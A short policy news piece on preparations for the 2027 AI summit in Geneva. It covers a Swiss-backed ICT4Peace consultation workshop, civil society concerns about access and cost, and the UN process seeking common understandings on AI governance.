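Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, and its government has already started consulting outsiders. According to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit*, the foundation ICT4Peace held a workshop in Zurich at the government's invitation, where about 40 people from government, business, academia and civil society discussed what the summit should try to achieve. Two Swiss ambassadors moderated, including the one in charge of the summit. Discussing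 aims this early could give outsiders some influence over the agenda, which they mostly lacked in Delhi. A Swiss foreign ministry adviser also told the Global Network Initiative's July meeting that the government wanted to involve people from the outset and work through existing groups.

Getting to Geneva may be harder than getting to Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo point to visas and to prices in one of the world's most expensive cities, and they want the hosts to help participants who can't afford to come. They also ask for dates that don't clash with major holidays and for civil society to help design the programme.

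The UN process will come closer to an agreed text in New York than it did in July. Under the 2025 resolution, the second pair of co-chairs must seek "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI, which will feed into a UN review of digital policy later in 2027. That review may also determine whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The co-chairs must take account of contributions from outsiders, but the consultations that produce the text will be between governments.
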